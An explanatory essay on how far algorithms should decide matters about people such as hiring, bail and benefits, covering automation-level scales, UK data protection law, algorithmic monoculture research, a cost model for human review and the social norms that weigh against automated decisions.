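# How much an algorithm should decide: setting the level of automation by the stakes and social norms of a decision

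## What does it mean for a decision to be more or less automated?

Employers, universities, banks and courts use algorithms to help them make decisions about people. An algorithm here is any procedure that a computer follows to turn facts about a case into an output such as a score, a ranking, or a yes or no. An organisation can let software just sort the paperwork, or let it reject applicants before anyone has read their files. A decision's level of automation is how much of it an algorithm makes, from none of it to all of it with no human able to intervene.

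The definition can be hard to apply because an algorithm may decide more for some people than for others within a single process, such as a round of hiring. Suppose 400 people apply for a job. A software filter removes everyone who lacks a required licence, which leaves 300, and another program scores and ranks their CVs. A recruiter reads the top 20 and invites six people to an interview, and a manager offers the job to one of them. Arguably the algorithm didn't decide the outcome for the person who got the job, since a manager chose them after an hour's conversation. For the applicant in 250th place, the ranking settled the outcome, because nobody read the application. This is true even though the software never issued a rejection and the employer may sincerely describe the ranking as a help to its recruiter. The applicant in 21st place is a harder case, because both their score and a person's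 decision to stop at 20 excluded them.

### Ten levels and four stages

The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody at the time could build a fully autonomous robot for the job, so the two engineers looked for ways to get some of the benefits of automation without one. They were also answering a popular notion, which Sheridan recalls in the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that a system is either automated or it is not. Their answer was a list of ten levels. Later authors usually cite it in a condensed form:

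| Who has the last word | Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| A human, unaided | 1 | Offers no help; the human takes every decision and action |
| A human, with advice | 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| | 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| | 4 | Suggests one option |
| A human, who must approve | 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| The computer, unless a human objects in time | 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
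| The computer | 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| | 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| | 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| | 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The steps between levels differ in size. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the human doesn't respond. If the recruiter goes on holiday, no rejections go out at level 5, but all of them do at level 6. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the human finds out afterwards, which matters when an applicant complains and somebody has to reconstruct what happened.

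The title of Sheridan and Verplank's original table restricted their list to "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). Hiring somebody takes many such steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) partly addresses this problem by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system is rated with four numbers instead of one.

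In the hiring example, the licence filter is at the top of the scale at every stage. The software collects the form, compares it with the requirement, selects rejection and sends the email. The ranking program also gathers and analyses information without help, but it chooses at about level 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few, and the recruiter writes the invitations. The interview is almost entirely manual. For the offer, a manager chooses and the personnel system generates the contract. Hardly anyone would mind such a high level of automation in that last stage.

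Research on automation at work supports that intuition. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, reviewed the literature and concluded that automating information gathering, analysis and execution tends to bring more benefits, fewer problems and readier acceptance than automating the choice. But the stages overlap. Ranking 300 applicants is formally analysis, but if the recruiter reads only 20 of the names, most of the choosing has been done by the time the ranking is finished.

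### Where the human comes in

In decision support, which corresponds to levels 2 to 4 at the choosing stage, an algorithm supplies a score or a recommendation and a human makes the decision. Human review means that a person checks the algorithm's output and can change it. The check may come before the output takes effect, as when a recruiter must approve each rejection (level 5) or has two days to stop it (level 6). It may also come later, on appeal. Ayrshire College's privacy notice, for example, lists a right to request human intervention and to challenge a decision. The timing matters a good deal to the decision subject, the person the decision is about. If review comes first, the employer has to look for the mistake, whereas an appeal requires the applicant to suspect one, and by then the post may have gone to somebody else.

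A decision is solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in it, and this is what usually triggers special duties in data protection law. According to the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, covers such decisions when they have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, says the article took effect on 5 February 2026 and describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime based on safeguards.

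Much then depends on what "meaningful" means. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives the regulator's test as whether a human can exercise real influence over a decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. By that test, a right of appeal does not make the original decision less automated, because an appeal comes after the decision applies. Under the ICO's earlier guide, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a process can still be solely automated if a human types in the data, but not if someone weighs up and interprets the result before applying it.

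Employers often misjudge how automated their own systems are. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools, according to the law firm Edwin Coe. Many described the tools as decision support, the legal blog Inside Privacy reports, but the regulator's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement in practice. The level of automation therefore depends on how an office uses its software as well as on the software itself. The same ranking tool can be at level 3 if the recruiter also opens files from the bottom half of the list, and close to level 10 if the recruiter forwards the top 20 unread. It is a separate empirical question whether people who do look at the files judge for themselves or show automation bias, which means following the machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

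### Fixed rules and learned models

The licence filter and the CV ranking are both algorithms, and a machine can apply either at level 10, but they were made in very different ways. A person wrote the filter's rule, which is that applicants without a licence don't get an interview. An exam cut-off is also a rule that someone wrote. If a university announces that it will admit everyone with 70 marks or more, an applicant with 68 can work out the result themselves, check that the university applied the rule correctly, and tell who is responsible for it.

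A learned model derives its rules from past cases instead of having a person write them. Developers give a program a large set of these cases, perhaps ten years of CVs with a record of whom the firm hired and later promoted. The program adjusts numerical weights on features of the CVs until its scores match the past outcomes as closely as possible, then applies those weights to new applicants. People still choose the data, the outcome to predict and usually the cut-off. But nobody decided that an eight-month gap in employment should lower an applicant's ranking by 40 places, and discovering that it does can take considerable work.

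How complex a system is hardly matters for legal purposes. Under the ICO's draft guidance, automated decision-making need not involve complex algorithms or artificial intelligence. The regulator's stock example of a solely automated decision uses a simple rule, in which a factory's system measures each worker's output and sets their pay for the shift accordingly.

The public seems less indifferent to whether a rule is fixed or learned. Inside Privacy reports from the ICO's work on recruitment that people can see value in CV filtering but are warier of tools that profile applicants, such as online behavioural assessments, because they worry about opacity, unfairness and bias. This is indirect evidence, since a CV filter may itself use a learned model, and a behavioural test is more intrusive however it works. Still, people have good reason to draw a line roughly between fixed and learned rules.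 Humans choose a published cut-off once, in advance, for everybody, and the computer only applies it. Fully automating such a rule leaves human authority more or less where it was, which is not true of a model whose rule nobody chose.

### Is one scale enough?

Several researchers think the ten levels did harm by placing human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line. Johnson and colleagues, who design robots to work alongside people, doubt that the levels are in the right order. If a machine filters the options and the human has no other way of knowing what they were, it is not obvious that the human who selects one has more power than the machine that supplied them. The recruiter in the hiring example is in this position, making the final decision on 20 applicants but having no say over the other 280.

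More broadly, they object that a level doesn't describe how the human and the machine work together. They propose going through a task function by function and listing what each needs from the other. Someone who has to approve an action, for instance, needs the reasoning behind it and some indication of the computer's confidence in it. Two recruiters could both work at level 5 even if one sees this information on the screen and the other sees only an "approve" button.

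Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the idea of levels but replaces the single scale with two, automation and human control. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, because no one has time to intervene. Playing the piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. Shneiderman most wants designs that are high on both, such as a surgical robot that lets the surgeon make finer incisions than a hand could. The critics disagree about whether to treat computers as teammates. Shneiderman rejects the idea, which is close to central in Johnson and Bradshaw's approach.

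Sheridan conceded part of the case against the levels, writing in a 2018 article that they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). That same year, a cognitive engineering journal published a special issue on the subject. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) sorts the contributions. Christopher Wickens and Mica Endsley, two of the field's best-known researchers, wanted to keep the levels in an extended form. Another contributor, Cummings, thought they were useful in design only for classifying systems.

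For decisions about people, though, classifying is much of what one needs. The scale still shows who has the last word, and recent papers still use single scales for that purpose. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked 448 software developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work, and sorted the answers into five levels. They considered the four stages but chose one ordered scale, because a single level per task let them compare very different tasks. The boundary they care most about includes the one between levels 5 and 6 of the older list, where human sign-off becomes optional. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) sets out 20 kinds of decision-making authority, again divided mainly by who decides, with a human deciding in ten and an AI in the other ten. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) covers AI systems that carry out tasks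 for a user, and its five levels follow the user's shrinking role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) lists those roles as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

Shneiderman's two axes also look different when applied to a decision about one person. An employer can audit its ranking software's scores, change the weights and switch the program off, even though nobody looks at the application in 250th place. Human control over the system can increase along with automation, but control over the individual case cannot, at least once human approval becomes optional. Some designs combine automation with control over the case, typically by having software gather and analyse information while a person chooses, and the four stages already describe those designs.

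Johnson and Bradshaw's point about filtered options is harder to answer. The level of automation at the choosing stage shows only who makes the final decision, so anyone using the scale should also note which cases or options the earlier stages kept from the human chooser.

### Which facts should set the level?

Such a description doesn't settle how automated a decision should be. Irons and colleagues collected factors from the research literature that could help set the level. Most concern the task or the worker, such as how complex, variable and uncertain the work is, whether staff need to keep their skills, and how many cases there are to handle. One entry instead covers high stakes and social or ethical reasons for keeping a human in direct control. Their example is that most publishers forbid authors from having a language model write a manuscript, although the technology can do it.

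That entry contains two separate criteria. The first is whether the decision is pivotal, meaning that its outcome is hard to reverse and largely determines a person's later liberty or opportunities. The second is whether strong social norms apply to it, meaning settled, shared expectations about who may make the decision, on what grounds and by what procedure.

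## What makes a decision pivotal, and should high stakes mean less automation?

People can agree on every fact about a refused loan and still disagree about whether the refusal was pivotal. The definition is easier to apply if one checks five things separately: how large the loss is, whether anyone can reverse it, how long it lasts, whether the person gets a second chance, and whether other decision-makers use the same model.

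### The parts of a pivotal decision

The size of the loss is how much worse off a wrong decision leaves the person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives the examples of a loan applicant who loses a house and a defendant who is denied bail and can't provide for dependants.

American courts have long treated the irreversibility of a punishment as a reason to consider the individual offender. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), as Cen and Raghavan recount, the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the offender's character and record. Two years later it held that defendants in capital cases are entitled to individual sentencing because the penalty is so serious and irrevocable. In 2012 it extended the principle to life sentences without parole for juveniles. The Court objected to the automatic application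 of a fixed rule written by legislators, so the same objection would count against a published cut-off as well as a learned model. Most decisions about people are only partly reversible, as when a court releases someone it wrongly detained but can't restore the three weeks they lost.

Duration is separate from reversibility, because a decision that is easy to reverse can still last for decades if nobody reverses it. The effects of a criminal sentence can also outlast the sentence itself. Cen and Raghavan cite the argument that all felony cases deserve individual sentencing, since a conviction can keep people from voting and from getting housing, work and public benefits well after their release.

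A mistaken decision is easier to bear when the person will get another chance. Developers usually build learned models to do well on average, and Cen (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, observes that people are often satisfied with averages when a decision is repeatable or the stakes are low. Someone who applies for 50 jobs can tolerate a filter that is wrong one time in ten, but a person wrongly denied parole at their only hearing gains nothing from correct decisions in other people's cases.

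### When one rejection becomes many

Applying elsewhere helps a rejected candidate much less if the next employer uses the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) credit the best-known form of this worry to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors, who warned that "algorithmic leviathans" could shut the same people out of a whole sector.

Creel also worked on *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the first study to measure the effect in real hiring. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random players, then used it to decide whether to recommend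 each applicant. The models mostly differed between employers, but 12 of the games were the same for every job. Pymetrics also reused a person's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant in later applications.

On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers seldom considered those further. If four employers each rejected that share independently, about 3% of applicants would be rejected by all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% were. My rough estimate ignores differences between jobs, but their own test, which used each job's actual rate, also found more applicants rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were rejected for all ten.

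Some of this excess would arise without any shared software, because weak applicants tend to do badly everywhere. The team compares its data with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms and found universal rejection about as often as chance predicts. But the researchers had designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because it removes much of the reason separate employers would reject the same people.

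A simulation partly answers the objection. The company ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was unsuitable for every job by the models' own standard. But an applicant would have needed to try 25 models to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. A recommendation also only passed the application to a recruiter.

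Buying from a different supplier may not solve the problem. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found in experiments that models sharing training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people, and that the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. An audit that compares only groups, such as men and women, could therefore miss it. For this reason, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) that researchers should look beyond single models to the setting where organisations use them.

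Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, however many algorithms the firms use, though sharing an algorithm may change which ten. They illustrate this with two firms that each hire one of three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate misses out in two of the six possible orders, or one in three. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one in three.

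This reply depends on the number of places being fixed. Welfare agencies, for example, needn't refuse anyone who qualifies. Cen and Raghavan describe a model that wrongly marks a few people as likely fraudsters. If many agencies adopt it, they all refuse the same people, and the mistake can persist because later models learn from the people the agencies accepted. Even in hiring, a shared model can make each score more pivotal without affecting unemployment, because a bad score lowers the applicant's ranking for every job at once instead of just one. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes this as a bottleneck, which people must get through to reach many different opportunities.

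### Two opposite conclusions

The usual advice is to automate less as the stakes rise. Parasuraman and colleagues recommended low to moderate levels of automation for choosing and carrying out an action when the stakes are high. Their reason, according to Irons and colleagues, was that a person who took no part in a decision may not understand the situation well enough to take over when the machine fails. Irons and colleagues add reasons from later research, including that people should have control over decisions for which others hold them responsible.

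The argument about people taking over from a machine applies better to control rooms than to personnel offices, because few recruiters have to step in within seconds and most can reopen a file the next week. But a caseworker who has approved a machine's recommendations for two years may have forgotten how to assess a file without them, and this loss of skill matters more when the decisions are important.

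Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation*, make a related case about medicine by distinguishing uncertainty from ambiguity. An imperfect test is uncertain, but its error rate is known, so software can calculate with it. An odd symptom that two doctors read differently is ambiguous, and it is hard for software to use because nobody can attach a probability to it. They conclude that doctors need to rely more on their own judgement when a case is ambiguous and when the stakes are high. Their point about ambiguity is persuasive, but it is less clear that high stakes call for more reliance on judgement, since a doctor's mistakes also do more damage when more is at stake.

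In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024), a law professor at the University of San Diego, draws the opposite conclusion. Lobel finds it puzzling that legislators insist most firmly on a human decider where mistakes do the most harm, since that is also where it matters most to use whichever decider makes fewer mistakes. Where a machine outperforms people, Lobel would give people a right to demand it and organisations a duty to use it, and would in some circumstances prohibit human intervention. Lobel argues that lawmakers should compare the machine with the human it would replace on performance, access, opacity, the detection of failures, the prospects for improvement and liability, but thinks they tend to judge machines against perfection instead.

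Lobel's main precedent is aviation, where aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. But altitude has a correct value that instruments can check continuously, and a pilot is still in the cockpit, while bail and hiring offer nothing comparable. Another of Lobel's examples is closer to a pivotal decision about a person. Many Americans with criminal records are legally entitled to have them cleared, which can restore their right to vote, but they have to apply. If the state cleared these records automatically, people would get a life-changing decision that they might otherwise never receive.

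### A simple model

High stakes alone don't favour either a human or an algorithm. Suppose a wrong decision costs the same amount, L, whoever makes it, and that the human is wrong in 10% of cases and the algorithm in 8%. The expected loss per case is then 0.10 × L for the human and 0.08 × L for the algorithm, so the algorithm has the lower expected loss whether L is $50 or $50,000. If the human had the lower error rate, the human would have the lower expected loss at both figures.

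High stakes do make accuracy more important relative to price. Suppose that the human's error rate is two percentage points lower than the algorithm's, and that the human costs $30 a case and the algorithm $1. If each error causes a loss of L dollars, the human is worth the extra $29 only if 0.02 × L is more than $29, which means that L must exceed $1,450. This is a good reason to automate low-stakes decisions and leave high-stakes ones to people, but only where people are more accurate.

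The same reasoning shows when human review is worth its price. Let d be the amount by which review lowers the error rate, and k the cost of reviewing one case. Review pays when

L × d > k.

Suppose that review lowers the error rate from 10% to 6%, so that d is 0.04, and costs $20. It then pays when L is more than $500. Over 10,000 cases, the office spends $200,000 and prevents 400 mistakes, or $500 for each one. The threshold rises quickly as reviewers become less effective:

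| Fall in the error rate (d) | A $20 review pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | $500 |
| 0.01 | $2,000 |
| 0.001 | $20,000 |
| 0 or below | Never |

To use this model, we only need to know whether a mistake costs more than the threshold, not the exact price of liberty. For pivotal decisions, it usually will. If L is $50,000, a $20 review is worth its cost even if it prevents only five mistakes in 10,000 cases. If d can be kept at 0.04, a review is worth up to $2,000, which would pay for a proper interview.

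All of this assumes that review lowers the error rate, which isn't guaranteed. If reviewers overturn more right decisions than wrong ones, d is negative, and review does more damage as the stakes rise. In that case Lobel's proposal to prohibit intervention makes sense.

An organisation that counts only its own losses will review too few cases, because it pays the cost of review, k, while the decision subject bears most of L, the loss from a wrong decision. An employer with 300 applicants, for example, loses little by overlooking one good candidate, but that candidate may lose a career. This is a reason not to leave the level of automation entirely to employers.

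### What the model leaves out

In the model, a mistake has one fixed cost, but an appeal can recover some of it. If people who are wrongly refused a benefit lose $5,000 each, and half of them later win an appeal and get everything back, the average mistake costs $2,500. An appeal can't recover anything after an execution. When mistakes are reversible, an office can let the computer act and rely on appeals, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but a person should approve irreversible decisions first, at level 5 or below. Level 6 is a poor fit for them because a mistake takes effect if nobody objects in time.

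The model also assumes that the error rates are known, but for many pivotal decisions nobody can measure them properly. Cen and Raghavan point out that when a judge refuses bail, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have come to court. A university doesn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have done. An algorithm may also do worse on people unlike those in its training data, as one would expect if a British court used one trained on American cases.

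For a single decision, this uncertainty doesn't change the expected loss, which is the same whether the error rate is exactly 5% or equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Over many decisions, however, an office can try to find out which rate it has. If people decide a random sample of cases without seeing the algorithm's score, the office can see where the two disagree, investigate, and raise the level of automation later. An office that automates everything from the start can't make this comparison. When mistakes are serious, the information justifies the extra work of having people decide the sample.

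Scale creates a different problem when mistakes have a common cause. A hundred recruiters who each misjudge 5% of their files will probably do so for different reasons. A single algorithm with the same error rate may make most of its mistakes about one kind of applicant, such as people who took time off to care for a parent. The two cases are equally bad under the model above, but an applicant's twentieth rejection can hurt more than the first. As Bommasani and colleagues note, long unemployment can use up savings, damage health and discourage people from looking for work.

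Shared mistakes can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each one individually. If two firms share a ranking of candidates, the second firm repeats the first one's errors, whereas an independent ranking would add new information. Comparing one human with one algorithm, as Lobel recommends, would miss this effect.

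On the other hand, a single model is easier to inspect than a hundred recruiters, and Hedden and Raghavan count this in favour of shared algorithms. But an inspection that looks only at overall results can miss disparities in individual jobs. Across all its jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants. American regulators may investigate when the ratio of these rates falls below 0.8, and here it was 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, they found significant disparities below that threshold for Black applicants in 10.6% of the jobs they could test. A recruiter who reviews one file at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern, so adding a human to each case does little about errors of this kind. They call for regular audits of the whole system.

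Finally, the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. For example, two deciders might each make ten mistakes in 100 bail cases. One wrongly detains eight people and wrongly releases two, while the other wrongly detains two and wrongly releases eight. If a wrongful detention costs $30,000 and a wrongful release $10,000, the first decider's mistakes cost $260,000 and the second's $140,000, although the two are equally accurate. Someone who thought wrongful releases were worse would rank them the other way round. Which decider's mistakes are worse therefore depends partly on values. When one kind of error is worse, it is also reasonable to automate the two outcomes to different levels. A benefits office could let software approve claims automatically but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker.

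### Making the required care grow with the harm

Cen and Raghavan argue that people have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule, a principle that covers several of these omissions. Accuracy is an average, so a rule that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about a particular person. When a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should presume that the rule doesn't fit the person, and impose the harm only when sufficiently confident that it does. When little is at stake, a cursory check is enough.

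How confident the decision-maker can be depends on individualisation, which is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account, and on uncertainty. More detail about the person usually helps, but too much can reduce confidence. If a hospital's model compares patients by their height and weight in every year of their lives, it will find few past patients who resemble the new one. Uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more facts can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty exists because the event itself is unpredictable. For example, a student's results may depend on friendships that haven't formed yet, so an admissions file can't include them.

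The more harm a decision could do, the more confidence it requires. Cen and Raghavan's extreme case is a decision to confine a newborn for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder. No amount of data could justify that decision, because too much of the child's life would still be undetermined.

They don't put numbers on harm, but a standard calculation from decision theory shows how the requirement could rise. Suppose that a severe measure does an amount of good B if the person really warrants it, and an amount of harm H if not. If p is the probability that the person warrants it, the measure is justified only when p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when

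p > H / (H + B).

If the harm and the benefit are equal, p has to be above 50%. If the harm is nine times as large, p has to be above 90%, and if it is 99 times as large, above 99%.

The right concerns the care taken over a decision, so the result doesn't settle whether it was violated. A court that sentenced people by coin toss would violate it even when the sentence was correct, while a careful decision could respect it and still turn out wrong. This makes the principle usable for bail, where the truth often never emerges. Before using a model, the decision-maker would have to assess the possible harm, justify the level of individualisation and show how the decision allows for uncertainty. The decision subject could later challenge any of these steps, but not merely because they disliked the outcome. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would have taken excessive resources or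 hurt others disproportionately, and the subject could then propose a better procedure without those drawbacks.

Cen and Raghavan accept the objection that human judgement has exceptions too, but they think models deserve special attention because they repeat the same mistakes wherever organisations use them, and because it is hard to foresee whom they will fail. Even so, the right isn't always a reason to prefer a human decider. If the uncertainty comes from missing facts, a caseworker who can interview the applicant or telephone a former employer may be able to reduce it, which is a reason to automate the choice less. If it comes from the unpredictability of the future, the caseworker can't predict the outcome any better than the model can, and the better response is to choose a less harmful outcome, whoever makes the decision.

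## Which social norms count against letting an algorithm decide?

People can object to an automated decision even when little depends on it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, mention a computer grading a student's creative essay. The student could reasonably object that they wrote the essay for a person to read, even though the mark may not affect their future and software may well grade more consistently than a tired teacher.

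Objections like this appeal to social norms, and it is often unclear whether a norm matters in itself or only because it prevents mistakes. Real scandals seldom settle the question. For example, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, Daly blames Australia's robo-debt scheme, an automated system that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, on neglect of the norms of administrative justice. Since the debts were also wrong, we can't tell from this case whether people would have objected to the procedure if the amounts had been right.

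A useful test of an objection to automation is whether it would still hold if the machine made fewer mistakes than the person it would replace. If a patient wants a doctor to read a scan only because doctors misread fewer scans than software does, that reason disappears once the software does better. If the objection still holds, an automated decision might be able to respect the norm in some other way.

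| Norm | Does it still count if the machine is more accurate? | Can an automated decision respect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing | Partly | Sometimes, if the system can take in what the person wants to add |
| Reasons | Partly | Yes, if someone can state the real grounds and defend them |
| Individual judgement | Partly | Disputed |
| Mercy | Yes | Only if a person can still reduce the penalty |
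| Accountability | Yes | Yes, if a known person or body answers for the result |
| Authority | Yes | Only if those with the right to decide adopt the system and may delegate |

### Norms that are partly about accuracy

A hearing often supplies facts that a form leaves out. Barocas and colleagues describe a system that assessed whether people with illnesses qualified for a state-funded carer. In answer to a question about foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. A short conversation with the decision-maker would have corrected the error, but a better form would have too, and to that extent a hearing is a means to accuracy.

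If a court convicts someone in their absence on conclusive evidence, the verdict is correct, but the defendant never had a chance to answer the accusation. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan's view that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance rests on this kind of participation. On this view, an accurate verdict does not make up for denying the defendant that chance.

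Giving reasons also serves more than one purpose. Barocas and colleagues imagine a track coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. If the only shop sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster, the rule selects a fast team, at least until the shop changes its stock. A coach who had to explain the rule to a fast runner with small feet would probably start timing runners instead, so here the duty to give reasons improves accuracy. A refused borrower also wants reasons in order to know what to change before applying again, which even a perfectly accurate refusal would not reveal on its own.

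The demand for individual judgement is harder to define. A skilled driver with a red sports car may pay more for insurance because other people crash such cars. The insurer could fit a device that records how this driver drives, but it would still have to compare this driver with others. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, on whom Barocas and colleagues draw, concludes that such complaints are really about missing information.

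Some complaints would remain even if the insurer had all the information it wanted. Many American states limit how far car insurers may consider events such as the death of a spouse or child, even though bereavement can cause money trouble and so make claims more likely. These laws reflect the belief that people shouldn't pay for a misfortune they didn't cause. This norm restricts what a decision can be based on rather than who makes it. Software can follow it by leaving out the bereavement, though it may also have to ignore the bills a widower missed in the month his spouse died.

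Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which Binns defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. This goes further than Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception, which a sufficiently careful model could satisfy. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from patterns in whole populations.

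Schauer's point is a problem for both of them, because a judge who doubts an alibi draws on experience of earlier alibis. But unlike a model with a fixed list of inputs, a judge can decide that a fact nobody anticipated matters in this case.

### Norms that outlast accuracy

Mercy means giving someone a lighter penalty than they deserve, out of compassion. Greater accuracy can't replace it, because accuracy only establishes more firmly what the person deserves. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, point out that lawyers have argued since antiquity about whether to apply rules rigidly or make exceptions for compassion or justice. An office that installs software with no room for exceptions has chosen to apply rules rigidly, perhaps without noticing.

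Huq objects that nobody can have a right to mercy because it is discretionary. No prisoner has a right to a particular pardon, but prisoners could still complain if the government abolished pardons altogether. Governments can use algorithms without abolishing mercy because, as Huq notes, an official can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has produced its result.

Accountability matters most when something has gone wrong. Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud because of flawed software. Accurate software would have prevented those convictions, but every system makes some mistakes, and when one comes to light, somebody has to explain it, compensate the victim and perhaps resign. Barocas and colleagues warn that software can make it look as though nobody made the decision. Keeping somebody accountable doesn't always require a human to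 make each decision. A minister already answers for thousands of decisions that they never see, and could answer for a model's decisions too, provided that they can't pass the blame to the supplier.

Authority is the norm least related to accuracy. A stranger who knew the truth about a crime would still have no right to convict anyone of it. Huq thinks the American right to a jury trial would probably bar a machine from finding someone guilty. That right doesn't depend on evidence that juries are more accurate than judges.

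People can also breach this norm by accident. When programmers turn a benefits policy into code, they may find it vague about, say, whether a student living away from home belongs to the household. They have to pick an answer, so they make policy that no legislator or senior official approved. An agency can fix this by publishing the choice and having the responsible official adopt it. A jury can't fix a breach this way because it can't delegate its verdict.

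### What the software replaces

One person rarely decides alone on a loan, a job or a university place. Institutions use procedures that fix the criteria, divide up the work and allow for challenges, and they developed these partly because individual judgement is erratic. Barocas and colleagues therefore think it is wrong to compare an algorithm with a single person, as defenders of automation often do when they reply that people are biased and hard to understand too. Barocas and colleagues also quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that decision systems require reasons precisely because human deciders are inscrutable and prone to error. If so, the opacity of human minds is a reason to keep the same protections when an algorithm decides.

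How much an institution loses depends on what it automates. Software that applies an existing rule is consistent, but it can't take account of a fact that the form has no field for. A model that imitates past human judgements may reproduce their results without the reasons behind them, for example by giving essays high scores for sophisticated vocabulary whether or not they make sense.

The biggest change comes when an institution acts on a model's prediction of an outcome. Admissions staff who choose applicants by predicted grades no longer debate how to weigh achievement, character and need, only whether grades are the right thing to predict.

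Choosing a target for a model can improve decisions by forcing an institution to state its aim. Barocas and colleagues cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why. But a bad target can do a lot of harm. One health system wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, but used a model that predicted their costs. Black patients cost less than equally ill patients of other races, so the model underestimated their need.

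Barocas and colleagues do not object to automation itself. Banks use models to detect card fraud, and few people would demand a hearing about it, since American cardholders are usually liable for no more than $50. When a decision affects people's life chances, however, Barocas and colleagues expect the institution to justify its target, show that the system is accurate and give people some recourse. On this view, procedural norms become stricter as the stakes rise. They add that institutions could often provide these protections but are reluctant to, because doing so reduces the savings from automation.

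### When there is no correct answer

Accuracy can be compared only when a decision has a correct answer, and Solove and Matsumi argue that many decisions about people don't have one. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but the right sentence length depends on what punishment is for. A model can estimate the chance that someone will reoffend, but it can't establish how much that chance should add to the sentence. The chance also depends partly on the sentence, since prison changes people. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was similarly cautious in *State v. Loomis* (2016), holding that a risk score couldn't be the determinative factor in whether to supervise an offender in the community.

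Solove and Matsumi make the same point about university admissions. An admissions office wants to be consistent, but it also wants a varied class and some freedom to take an applicant with an unusual history. They think machines are bad at this because it involves being inconsistent on purpose. They also follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in treating emotion as part of ethical reasoning, and observe that algorithms don't have emotions.

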